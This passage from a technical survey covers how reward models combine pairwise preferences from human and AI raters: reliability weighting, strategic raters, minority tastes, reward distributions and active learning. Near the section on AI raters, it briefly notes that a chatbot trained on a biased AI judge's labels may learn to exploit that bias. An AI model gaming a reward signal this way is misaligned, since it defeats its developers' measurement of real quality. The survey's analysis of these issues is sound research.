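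The term in brackets is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so the pull towards a higher reward for the chosen item is stronger when the choice is surprising. The table shows this pull.

| Rater | Chooses the item better by 1 | Chooses the item worse by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β_s = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| β_s = 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| β_s = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β_s = −1 | −0.73 | −0.27 |

An unexpected choice by a reliable rater has nearly seven times the effect of the same choice by a rater with reliability β_s = 0.2. When β_s is negative, the choice lowers the estimated reward of the chosen item relative to the rejected one.

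Another approach is to keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula and multiply each comparison's log-likelihood by a confidence weight. The pull is then the weight times 1 − σ(d). This reduces an unreliable rater's influence but still models their choices as those of a fully reliable rater. For two items 1 unit apart, with half the comparisons made by raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and half by guessers, the estimated gap without weights is 0.47. Giving the guessers a weight of 0.1 raises it to 0.90, and only a weight of zero restores the full gap. If every rater has β_s = 0.5, the estimated gap is half the true one whatever the weights are. Putting β_s inside the logistic function corrects this if the βs are known.

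Weights can also be used directly in training a language model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two such methods. RE-PO uses an EM procedure to estimate the raters' reliability and the probability that each label is correct, then weights the training with these estimates. *Reliability-aware LLM alignment from inconsistent human feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the raters' reliability together with a consensus preference, then scales each model update according to how much the raters agree, adjusted for their reliability.

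All of these methods need information about which raters are reliable. They can estimate reliability together with the rewards, as Crowd-BT, BBQ and BoRaEM do, or take it from another source.

### Test questions with known answers

The most direct way to measure a rater's accuracy is to include some comparisons with known answers, but short tests are imprecise. A rater who is right 70% of the time will get 14 out of 20 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. Scores of 12 and 16 are both unremarkable for this rater, yet they imply weights of 0.41 and 1.39. Halving the standard error takes about 80 questions, more than twice as many comparisons as raters typically made in the image-compression study that Aczel and colleagues analysed.

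With preferences, an analyst also has to find questions that have right answers, and these are likely to be easy, such as a fluent answer against a garbled one. Under the rationality model, when the gap is 8, a rater with β_s = 1 chooses correctly 99.97% of the time and one with β_s = 0.5 does so 98% of the time. Twenty such questions could not distinguish them, although their accuracies on pairs 1 unit apart are 73% and 62%. The test is therefore useful for finding inattentive raters but not for ranking the rest.

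The analyst must also be able to check the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites studies in which many Mechanical Turk workers gave false answers to screening questions about their background, experience or devices to get access to better-paid tasks.

### Agreement with other raters

It is possible to estimate accuracy from agreement alone. Write 1 for a choice of the left-hand item and −1 for a choice of the right-hand one, and assume that the better item is on the left half the time. If two raters err independently, the average product of their choices is (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1). For three raters with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, the three products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, which correspond to agreement rates of 66%, 58% and 54%. An analyst who knows only these products can calculate

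(2p_1 − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64,

so the first rater is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Assuming that most raters do better than chance settles which.

With more raters there are many such equations, and a method called the Spectral Meta-Learner solves them approximately. It puts the covariances between the raters' choices into a matrix and finds the leading eigenvector, which has one entry v_s for each rater. Up to a common factor, the products v_i v_j match the matrix as closely as possible. The method then uses v_s as rater s's weight in a vote. If the errors are independent, v_s is roughly proportional to 2p_s − 1, which is close to the ideal log-odds weight for mediocre raters but too small for very good ones. At an accuracy of 60%, 2(2p_s − 1) is 0.40 and the log-odds weight is 0.41, while at 90% they are 1.60 and 2.20.

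Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, tested this method on simulated people comparing short clips of a walking robot. They varied how consistent each person was and how often the person reversed a choice by accident, which gave error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, similar to the 12% to 37% an earlier study found in real people. They created 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people). The spectral labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points, and more accurate than the best individual in nearly all. The advantage over the majority vote grew when crowd members differed more in accuracy, as the log-odds rule would predict.

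They also trained simulated robots on three tasks, using labels from two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because its spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than its majority votes. With that crowd, robots trained on the spectral labels did better on all three tasks than those trained on majority votes. With the other crowd, the two sets of labels were about equally accurate, and the robots' results differed less. The researchers suggest that small gains in accuracy compound, because a better reward model leads to better behaviour for the crowd to compare next. They averaged only six of the ten runs, leaving out the best two and the worst two.

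Copying does more damage when the accuracies are estimated from agreement than when the analyst knows them. Suppose one rater is 90% accurate, and two others are 60% accurate and always agree with each other. The average product is 1 for the two copiers and 0.16 for the expert with either of them. The same calculation as before gives the copiers an accuracy of 100% and the expert 58%. These estimates are wrong because agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the raters have no other reason to agree.

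Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd in which eleven people wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, when the robot tended to do one or the other, the weights of the two groups fell on opposite sides of zero, so the vote counted the minority's choices in reverse. Later, when the robot could do both, the groups chose alike and the weights no longer separated them. In a larger crowd, split 110 to 40, Chhan and colleagues sorted people into two groups by weight and combined the votes within each group. The labels had error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. The weights can therefore be used to identify people with a different preference or to overrule them, and which use is fair depends on why the groups disagree.

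The method requires every rater to judge every pair, but many comparison datasets have only one rater per pair. Chhan and colleagues used no human data.

### Stated confidence

A single weight for each rater does not account for some comparisons being easier than others. A rater who is right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the other half has an average accuracy of 75%, which gives a constant weight of 1.10. If the rater can tell which pairs are which, the ideal weights are 2.94 and 0.20. Asking raters how sure they are of each choice could provide this information. If their stated probabilities are calibrated, the weight for a choice made with confidence c is ln(c/(1 − c)).

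This formula gives overconfident raters too much weight. Someone who claims to be 99% sure but is right only 80% of the time gets a weight of 4.60 instead of 1.39. That is enough to overrule eleven independent raters who are each 60% accurate, while the correct weight would overrule only three. An analyst with enough past answers can replace each stated confidence with how often the rater was right at that level, which is 80% in this example. If some raters exaggerate and others are too modest, the analyst has to make this correction separately for each person.

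For matters of taste, calibration also depends on what counts as a correct choice. The standard could be the same rater's choice on another day or the choice of most other raters. Someone with firm but unusual taste could be well calibrated by the first standard and badly calibrated by the second. Raters' confidence in their own taste is therefore not a suitable weight for estimating what the group prefers, unless the analyst has checked it against the group's choices.

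A model's confidence has similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) assigns weights to the members of an ensemble of reward models, not to the raters. Each member turns its input into a bell curve over a set of hidden features before computing a reward. A member counts as more confident the further this curve is from a fixed reference curve, on the reasoning that a network that extracts no information from an input will return the reference curve. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and each member's weight is proportional to the exponential of this divergence. A member with a divergence of 5 therefore has about 55 times the weight of one with a divergence of 1.

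This calculation doesn't check whether confident members are right. The method also doesn't use the raters' identities, so it cannot learn that one of them guesses. Xue and colleagues used 100 simulated annotators with different flaws and reported consistent improvements over existing methods on movement and object-handling tasks. They also forced the hidden features strongly towards the reference curve, which kept the rewards within a narrow range, so the improvements may not have come from the weights alone.

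### Past accuracy and honest reports

Where the right answer eventually comes to light, an analyst can update the weights from a rater's record. Raters who know this may change their answers to gain influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study this problem for raters who report a probability x that one answer is better than another. The system averages the reports using the current weights, later observes the outcome p (1 or 0), and multiplies each rater's weight by

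1 − α(x − p)²,

where α is a small number that controls how quickly the weights change. With several questions in a round, it uses the average squared error.

Raters minimize their expected squared error by reporting honestly. If a rater believes the probability is q and reports x, the expected squared error is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which is smallest when x = q. With q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected squared error of 0.21, and exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30.

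Other reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration. In an example from the 2026 paper, a report within 0.2 of the outcome earns a weight of 1, a report within 0.5 earns 0.5, and anything further away earns nothing. Someone who believes the probability is 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly but 0.6 from reporting 80% or more. Hao and Duan compare this temptation to the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to make their forecasts more influential.

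They also show that weights based on agreement reward people for siding with the majority. If N equally reliable raters vote and m of them choose A, the probability that A is better is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(2m − N)),

where p is their common accuracy. This is the log-odds rule with equal weights. Let five raters each have an assumed accuracy of 60%, and let four of them choose A. If the fifth also chooses A, the formula gives an 88% chance that the fifth rater was right. If the fifth chooses B, it gives 23%. An algorithm that updates reliability from these figures raises the fifth rater's estimate in one case and lowers it in the other. A rater who wants influence and expects the others to choose A should therefore choose A too, whatever they think of the items. This would also create correlated errors, which make later agreement less informative.

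Hao and Duan's proof that raters report honestly assumes that raters want to maximize their expected total weight. However, a rater's influence on the average depends on their share of everyone's weight. Since the same outcome also changes the other raters' weights, the best report for increasing that share can differ slightly from the honest one.

They prove that, after T rounds with N raters, the average squared error of the combined reports exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(ln N/(2T)). With five raters, this limit is 0.38 after 50 rounds and 0.12 after 500. The guarantee is weak at first, since always reporting 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25. At the weekly pace they give as an example, 500 rounds would take almost ten years. The weights can do better than the guarantee. In a 500-round simulation, the best of five raters ended up with over 90% of the total weight,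 but that rater was unusually easy to identify because their reports were within 0.1 of the truth, while the next best rater's were about 0.5 away.

Concentrating the weight on one rater can also waste information. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. The log-odds rule would use all five, but a system can meet a guarantee measured against the best single rater while being right only 80% of the time.

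In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan used their weights to train GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether a radio channel was busy. The reports came from a dataset with five software-defined radios and about 500,000 transmissions. Across 20 rounds of training, their rule improved on the untrained model more than the alternatives did, which included the median report and weights estimated by EM. The test shows that better labels help the model, but here the system can check afterwards whether the channel was busy. For most preferences, no later measurement settles which item was better. The 2024 paper proposes using customers' experience instead, though its simulations generate both the raters' preferences and the outcomes at random.

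### Trust that can turn negative

The log-odds weight is negative for a rater who is right less than half the time. At 10% accuracy it is −2.20, so this rater's vote for A is as strong a reason to choose B as a vote for B from a rater with 90% accuracy. But a score just under 50% on a short record is weak evidence that a rater is usually wrong. If the rater is actually right slightly more than half the time, a negative weight counts each of their votes as evidence for the option they rejected.

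In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini and colleagues train a neural reward model together with a rationality parameter for each rater, which they call the rater's trust. They rescale the trust values so that the largest absolute value is 1, and also multiply each rater's contribution to the reward training by a confidence weight proportional to the absolute value of their trust. Trust therefore scales a rater's influence twice, so a rater with a trust of 0.25 has one sixteenth of the influence of a rater with a trust of 1 when their choices are equally surprising. They add the confidence weight because a guesser's trust takes time to fall, and until then the guesses still affect the rewards.

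As in BoRaEM, reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards equal and the same positive trust in every rater, so the first training step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If reliable raters outnumber reversers, this step moves the rewards in roughly the right direction. Trust in raters who disagree with those rewards then falls, sometimes below zero, which reinforces that direction.

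They tested this with four simulated raters, each of whom judged 256 pairs that no other rater saw. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned rewards had the correct orientation, defined as a correlation above 0.5 with the true rewards.

| Raters | Rewards equal at the start | Large random rewards at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guesser | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reverser | 100% | 36% |
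| 1 reliable, 3 reversers | 0% | 62.5% |

With a random start, trust first shifts toward the raters who happen to agree with the random rewards. The outcome of an equal start follows the larger group, even when that group is wrong. In tests of all 66 possible mixtures of ten raters, the equal start succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversers, and about half the time when the two groups were the same size.

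A rater who consistently gives the opposite answer can be more useful than one who guesses, if the method learns to reverse those answers. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two guessers and one reverser gave a final score of 533. Replacing the reverser with a third guesser reduced it to 263. Averaged over four such pairs of rater mixtures, the advantage of having a reverser was 98 points, and it disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. In another test with the first mixture, the full method scored about 950. It scored about 550 without the confidence weights and about 850 when the flipping model replaced the trust values.

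In a harder task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole. When one of the four raters consistently reversed their answers, the success rate stayed close to zero for the standard method, which weights all raters equally. Hosseini and colleagues report about 85% for their method, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. Two methods for detecting unreliable comparisons without using the raters' identities did worse than theirs, but neither was designed for such a rater.

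The simulated reversers behaved almost exactly as the model assumes. When one rater reversed only some of the time, the trust value settled near zero or slightly above it, which is appropriate for someone whose reversed and normal choices cancel out. All the raters in the experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how often real raters reverse their choices consistently enough for a negative weight to be useful.

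### Combining human and AI raters

AI raters can label many more pairs than people can, but labels from one AI system may share the same errors. A lower weight reduces the effect of a shared bias without removing it. Let b be the bias in the AI estimate of some reward gap, and let v_AI and v_H be the variances of the AI and human estimates due to limited data. If the human estimate is unbiased and the AI estimate gets a share w of the total weight, the expected squared error of the combination is

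w²(b² + v_AI) + (1 − w)² v_H.

It is smallest when w = v_H/(v_H + v_AI + b²).

Suppose the gap is the value of padding an answer with an extra paragraph, and its true value is 0. People have made 100 comparisons between padded and unpadded answers, which gives a standard error of 0.2. An AI rater that values padding at 0.5 has made 10,000, with a standard error of 0.02. Pooling all the labels gives an estimate of about 0.5, with a very narrow posterior. The best weight for the AI estimate is only 14%, which gives a typical error of 0.19, hardly better than the 0.20 from the human labels alone. A million AI labels would give practically the same result. Choosing this weight would also require knowing the AI rater's bias, b, and an analyst who knew b could subtract it instead.

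An analyst can estimate b if the two kinds of rater judge similar pairs. One option is to add a bias term to the model of the AI rater's choices, as BARP does for raters who favour a group of items:

P(AI prefers i to j) = σ(β(r_i − r_j + b(x_i − x_j))),

where x_i measures how padded item i is, while the human choices follow σ(r_i − r_j). The human choices provide the reference point that BARP lacks, on the assumption that people have no such bias themselves. The value of padding then comes from the human labels alone, because b absorbs whatever the AI labels imply about it. The AI labels still help to estimate the value of everything else, such as accuracy or clarity. This works only for biases that the analyst has thought to include.

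If the aim is an average over many pairs, the analyst can correct the AI labels without knowing what causes the bias. Suppose an AI rater prefers a new version of a chatbot to the old one on 62% of 10,000 prompts. People compare the two versions on a random 400 of these prompts and prefer the new one on 54%, while the AI rater prefers it on 61% of the same 400. The estimated bias is 7 points, so the corrected figure is 55%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Its standard error depends on how often people and the AI rater disagree on individual prompts. It is about 2.3 points if they disagree on 20% and 1.6 points if they disagree on 10%, compared with 2.5 points for the 400 human labels alone.

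The correction is reliable only for the kind of answers that people checked. If the developers train the chatbot on the AI rater's labels, the chatbot may learn to write answers that exploit the bias, and the 7 points measured earlier would no longer be enough.

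## When disagreement is a difference in preference and not an error

Methods that estimate reliability from the raters' choices alone rest on an argument with four steps:

1. There is one preference ordering to find.
2. Raters depart from it through errors that are independent of one another.
3. Raters who agree with the others are therefore probably accurate.
4. Their choices should therefore count for more.

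If most raters do better than chance, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and the log-odds rule then gives step 4. Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about people. If people want different things, a rater can disagree with everyone else and still report their own preference perfectly.

### Where the argument works

The raters in FaceAge were all judging the same fact, which of two people was older. A rater who often disagrees with the majority is probably wrong, and the true ages can confirm it. Disagreement is also a sign of error when raters are inattentive, even on a matter of taste. Someone who clicks without reading expresses no preference and has no reason to make the same mistakes as anyone else.

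How much the weights help depends on how many such raters there are. Shejole and colleagues found that on FaceAge as collected, from which the organisers had already removed the worst raters, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model put 79.0% of pairs in the right order and BoRaEM 79.2%. On 11,763 judgements of which passage was harder to read, the figures were 68.0% and 69.6%. The gains were much larger in simulations where β_s ranged evenly from −1 to 1, so that half the raters tended to choose the worse item. When β_s ranged only from 0 to 1, the ordinary model did comparatively well, and with few comparisons the extra rater parameters were a slight disadvantage.

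Raters who compare language model answers can disagree about facts or about taste. A vote for an answer that names the wrong president is probably a mistake, but a vote for a longer answer may reflect the rater's taste. A model that gives each rater a single reliability treats both kinds of disagreement as error.

### Seventy to thirty

Suppose ten raters each compare x with y twenty times. Seven always choose x and three always choose y, so x wins 140 of the 200 comparisons. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates a reward gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance of choosing x.

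The rationality model can fit the record far better than the ordinary model. With β_s = 1 for the seven, β_s = −1 for the three and a gap of 5, each of the 200 choices has a probability of 99.3%, and the log-likelihood is −1.3, compared with −122 for the ordinary model. A larger gap would fit even better, and only the prior limits its size. The model therefore assigns near-certainty to x being better and classifies the three people as reversers. Shejole and colleagues call a worker with β_s = −1 "adversarial", but three honest people who like y would also fit that description.

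Ruling out negative reliabilities does not help much. The guessing model can set q_s to 0 for the three and treat their sixty identical choices as coin flips. Its log-likelihood is then about −42, still much higher than −122, and x is again almost certain to be better.

A minority with different preferences usually disagrees with the majority on only some pairs. Suppose 30 raters out of 100 prefer short answers, length decides one pair in ten, and everyone agrees on the rest. The 30 agree with the majority 90% of the time, which gives each of them a log-odds weight of 2.2. If the other 70 have an estimated accuracy of 99%, each has a weight of 4.6, and together they hold 83% of the total weight. The minority loses influence over the length of answers and also over their accuracy, where its members want the same as everyone else.

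Suppose instead that all ten raters are torn, and each chooses x seven times in ten. Again x wins about 140 of 200 comparisons, so the pooled data are the same. The difference appears only when a rater judges the same pair more than once. In the split group nobody contradicts themselves, while in the torn group two answers by one rater differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If each rater had judged the pair only once, both groups would typically have produced seven votes for x and three for y.

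Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, put this in general form. Count a choice of x as 1 and a choice of y as −1, and let m_s be rater s's average over many repetitions. Then

P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with themselves) = Var(m_s)/2,

where the variance is taken across raters. They also consider people who have no preference and flip a coin because the form requires a choice. The table shows four populations that produce the same pooled data.

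| Population | Share choosing x | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts themselves | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always x, 30% always y | 70% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses x 7 times in 10 | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Half choose x 9 times in 10, half 5 in 10 | 70% | 42% | 34% | 0% |
| 40% always x, 60% have no preference | 70% | 42% | 30% | 60% |

In the last population, nobody prefers y. Saravanan and colleagues prove that ordinary choices without raters' identities determine only the first column of percentages. Repeated answers determine how much raters differ, and a "no preference" button determines how many have no preference.

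Fifty repeated pairs would easily separate the first two populations, since the expected numbers of contradictions are 0 and 21. Separating the second from the third would take a few hundred pairs. The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so people who remember what they chose will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data.

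### How much real disagreement is error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of paired chatbot answers, with several raters judging each pair. Not counting pairs where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and recorded likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

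| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from rater error. The coding supports a weaker claim, that raters often had a reason to differ. It doesn't show how often they acted on that reason, because many pairs of answers differ in length and a reader could attribute even a random click to length. The coders also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

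*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts in MultiPref, where two raters from each group judged every pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The groups may have different standards, but independent errors could also produce this result. If there were no ties and every rater independently chose the worse answer 18% of the time, the two groups would still contradict each other in about 9% of the cases where both were unanimous.

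Two other results in the same study are harder to explain by independent error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement should fall as the gap in quality grows. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched chatbots and 51% between widely separated ones. These gaps are between the chatbots' average scores, so a particular pair of answers could still be close. Three AI judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If a developer added such judges to the raters and weighted everyone by agreement, the crowdworkers would gain influence.

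Carelessness does not explain all disagreement between raters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to record how much of each answer raters read, and found no association between reading less and disagreeing more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's judgements varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a collection of human judgements. Most raters' judgements varied less than random answers would. Raters' inconsistency formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters to remove.

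This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that all disagreement is error, but not to estimate how much of it is. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, different people judged each pair, and the table of four populations shows why such data can't distinguish raters who are each undecided from raters who have firm but opposing preferences.

### A consensus and personal tastes

Where raters judge many different pairs, a model can look for tastes that explain several of their choices at once. Someone who chose the shorter answer in five pairs will probably choose it in the sixth. Simpson and Gurevych criticise earlier crowd methods, including Crowd-BT, for treating such patterns as labelling errors. In their own model, crowdGPPL, the reward of item i for rater s is

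r_s(i) = t(i) + Σ_c v_c(i) w_c(s).

Here t(i) is the consensus reward, v_c(i) is the item's score on the c-th taste, and w_c(s) is how strongly rater s shares that taste, which is negative if the rater has the opposite taste. The probability that the rater chooses i over j is Φ(r_s(i) − r_s(j)). All three functions have Gaussian process priors, so similar items get similar scores and, if the analyst has information about the raters, similar raters get similar tastes. The priors shrink tastes towards zero if they aren't needed to explain the data.

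In the 70/30 example, one taste is enough to explain the split without treating any rater as a reverser. Let x score 2 more than y on that taste, let w be 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, and let the consensus gap be zero. The gap is then 2 in favour of x for the majority and 2 in favour of y for the minority, so each rater chooses their favourite 98% of the time.

The consensus is less certain. If w is 0.6 for the majority and −1.4 for the minority, and the consensus favours x by 0.8, every rater's gap is the same as before. The choices determine what each group prefers, but only the priors can distinguish a consensus gap of 0 from one of 0.8.

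Simpson and Gurevych tested the model on people's preferences among types of sushi. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's held-out choices.

| People and training data | One model for everyone | Separate model per person | crowdGPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 5 pairs each | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 100 people, 20 pairs each | 65% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 people, 10 pairs each | 65% | 75% | 76% |

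Sharing information between people helped most when each person had made only five choices. With twenty choices each, a separate model for each person did almost as well. The test favoured separate models because each person's choices came from a ranking they had given, so nobody could contradict themselves.

The gains were smaller in the harder task of predicting which of two arguments from online debates people found more convincing. The data came from 1,442 raters, and the test set covered new topics. For the consensus, crowdGPPL was right 79% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that ignored the raters' identities and 75% for Crowd-BT followed by a Gaussian process. For individual raters' choices, the figures were 72%, 71% and 69%. Treating disagreement as error, as Crowd-BT does, was therefore less accurate here than ignoring who the raters were, although part of the shortfall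 may come from the two-stage method, since Crowd-BT does not use the text.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Most reward models have no information about the rater, so they have to combine different raters' preferences into one number. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that the rewards fitted by the Bradley–Terry model rank the items by Borda count, which is the average probability that an item beats another item. The name comes from a voting rule that gives the same order.

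Suppose 60% of raters rank three items x, y, z, the other 40% rank them y, z, x, and all of them choose accordingly. Item x beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count, or average win rate, is 60%. Item y beats x 40% of the time and always beats z, so its Borda count is 70%. Item z beats x 40% of the time and never beats y, so its Borda count is 20%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are 0 for x, 0.31 for y and −1.24 for z. The model therefore ranks y first and predicts that y will be chosen over x 58% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer x. If z were removed from the comparisons, the model would rank x first.

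Raters can exploit this. If the 60% claimed to prefer z to y, y's Borda count would fall to 40%, z's would rise to 50%, and their favourite, x, would come first with 60%.

The theorem assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often. In MultiPref each prompt has only two answers, so the answer with the higher Borda count is the majority's choice. How a reward model combines preferences across prompts depends on which inputs its network represents similarly, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

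A Borda count also does not measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and might mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of reward by reading an irrelevant paragraph, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises the average reward by 1.2. If the 20% gained only 2, it would lower the average by 0.4. In both cases, 80% of choices favour leaving the grant out.

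So no method could recover the average from these choices. The researchers prove that in general even unlimited comparisons do not determine which items have the higher average reward. They do when the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every item, as in Thurstone's Case V. A grant that matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest does not meet that condition.

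### Rewards with a spread

Raters may divide evenly between two answers because the answers are equally bland, or because each delights some people and annoys others. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single reward, so it can represent either case only as a reward gap of zero. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often predicted a clear winner for pairs that divided the raters, much as they did for pairs on which raters agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every rater's choice instead of only the majority's.

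Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of rewards. In one version, the reward of answer i follows a bell curve with mean μ_i and standard deviation s_i, and the probability of choosing i over j is

Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²) ).

In another version, the network assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. The spread of these probabilities represents aleatoric uncertainty, which here includes both differences between raters and wavering by a single rater, so it can't distinguish the two.

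Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a collection in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The data given to the model did not include the criterion used for each pair. They measured the share of the variation in reward that the text of the answers explained. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data showed that the method had detected the hidden difference in criteria.

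They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version with fixed reward levels did so for 32% when they compared the averages, but for 13% when they compared the lowest 1% of each answer's range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66% with either comparison, while the standard model's was 68%.

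The spreads are hard to interpret, however. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 10 leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Comparisons with varied opponents can still show that one answer has a wider spread than another. Suppose all opponents have a standard deviation of 1. Against an opponent whose mean is 2 units lower, an answer with a standard deviation of 1 wins 92% of the time, and an answer with a standard deviation of 3 wins 74%. Against an opponent whose mean is 2 units higher, they win 8% and 26%. But if people have compared only two answers, and one wins 70% of the time, the gap between their means could be 0.74 with both standard deviations at 1, or 1.66 with one of them at 3.

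Fang and colleagues solve this with two additional yes-or-no labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let a_1 and a_2 be the reward thresholds for these labels, let q_1 and q_2 be the probabilities that the answer passes them, and let z_k = Φ⁻¹(q_k). Then

s = (a_2 − a_1)/(z_1 − z_2) and μ = a_1 + s z_1.

In this example, the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. This solution requires everyone to use the same thresholds, a problem with grades that comparisons were meant to avoid.

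The researchers report consistent improvements on four collections with divided raters, both in predicting preferences and in training language models. However, they made the extra labels by applying thresholds to scores from other reward models or AI judges, so each answer had one label per threshold rather than a proportion based on people's judgements. The estimated spread may therefore partly reflect how hard those scores are to predict from the text, and better predictions do not show that it measures disagreement between people.

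### What a combined preference could mean

Even complete knowledge of everyone's rewards would leave a question open. Suppose a developer must choose among three answer styles for two groups of users whose rewards can be compared with each other.

| Style | Reward for the 70% | Reward for the 30% | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| y | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 4 |
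| z | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The majority prefers x to either alternative, the average is highest for y, and the worst-off group does best with z. A developer who has to give everyone the same style must choose among these three rules. If each person can have their own style, the 70% should get x and the 30% should get z. More data would make the numbers in the table more precise, but would not show which column to use. That depends on what the system is for and on what its users owe one another.

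The rules also require different information. Pairwise choices are enough to find the majority's preference. Personal rewards require the raters' identities and a way to tell which tastes a new user shares. Averaging requires measuring different people's rewards in a common unit. If the 30% valued y at 1 instead of 4, they would make the same choices, but the average for y would be 6.6 and x would come first. The worst-off rule requires a common unit too, and someone has to decide which groups count. Choosing answers by the lowest 1% of their rewards, as in the test with harmful prompts, resembles this rule but doesn't require anyone to name groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, since the people who hold them may want something harmful.

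Weighting raters by their agreement with others favours the majority's preference, even if nobody has chosen that as the goal. An analyst who wants to discount carelessness but not unusual taste can instead show raters some pairs twice, with the sides swapped. Raters who always click on the left will contradict themselves every time, and those who guess will do so half the time. Raters with a firm preference, however unusual, will not. Raters who are torn will also contradict themselves on close pairs, so the check should include pairs whose items differ clearly.

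## Choosing which comparison to ask, and whom

Repeating a pair uses a comparison that could have gone to a new pair, and few studies have the budget to compare every pair even once. In active learning, the analyst chooses each comparison based on the answers so far. This requires estimating how informative an answer will be before a rater gives it.

The usual measure is expected information gain, which is based on entropy. If a rater will choose the first item with probability p, the entropy of the choice in bits is

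h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% or 90%, and 0 when the choice is certain. Ideally, the analyst would ask for the comparison whose answer will, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over rewards. But calculating this directly takes a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate pair. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid the problem with an equivalent formula that needs only the current posterior:

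information gain = h(average p) − average of h(p).

Both averages are over the posterior. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next choice and the second is the aleatoric part of that uncertainty, so the difference is the epistemic part. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives the derivation line by line.

### Two pairs at 50%

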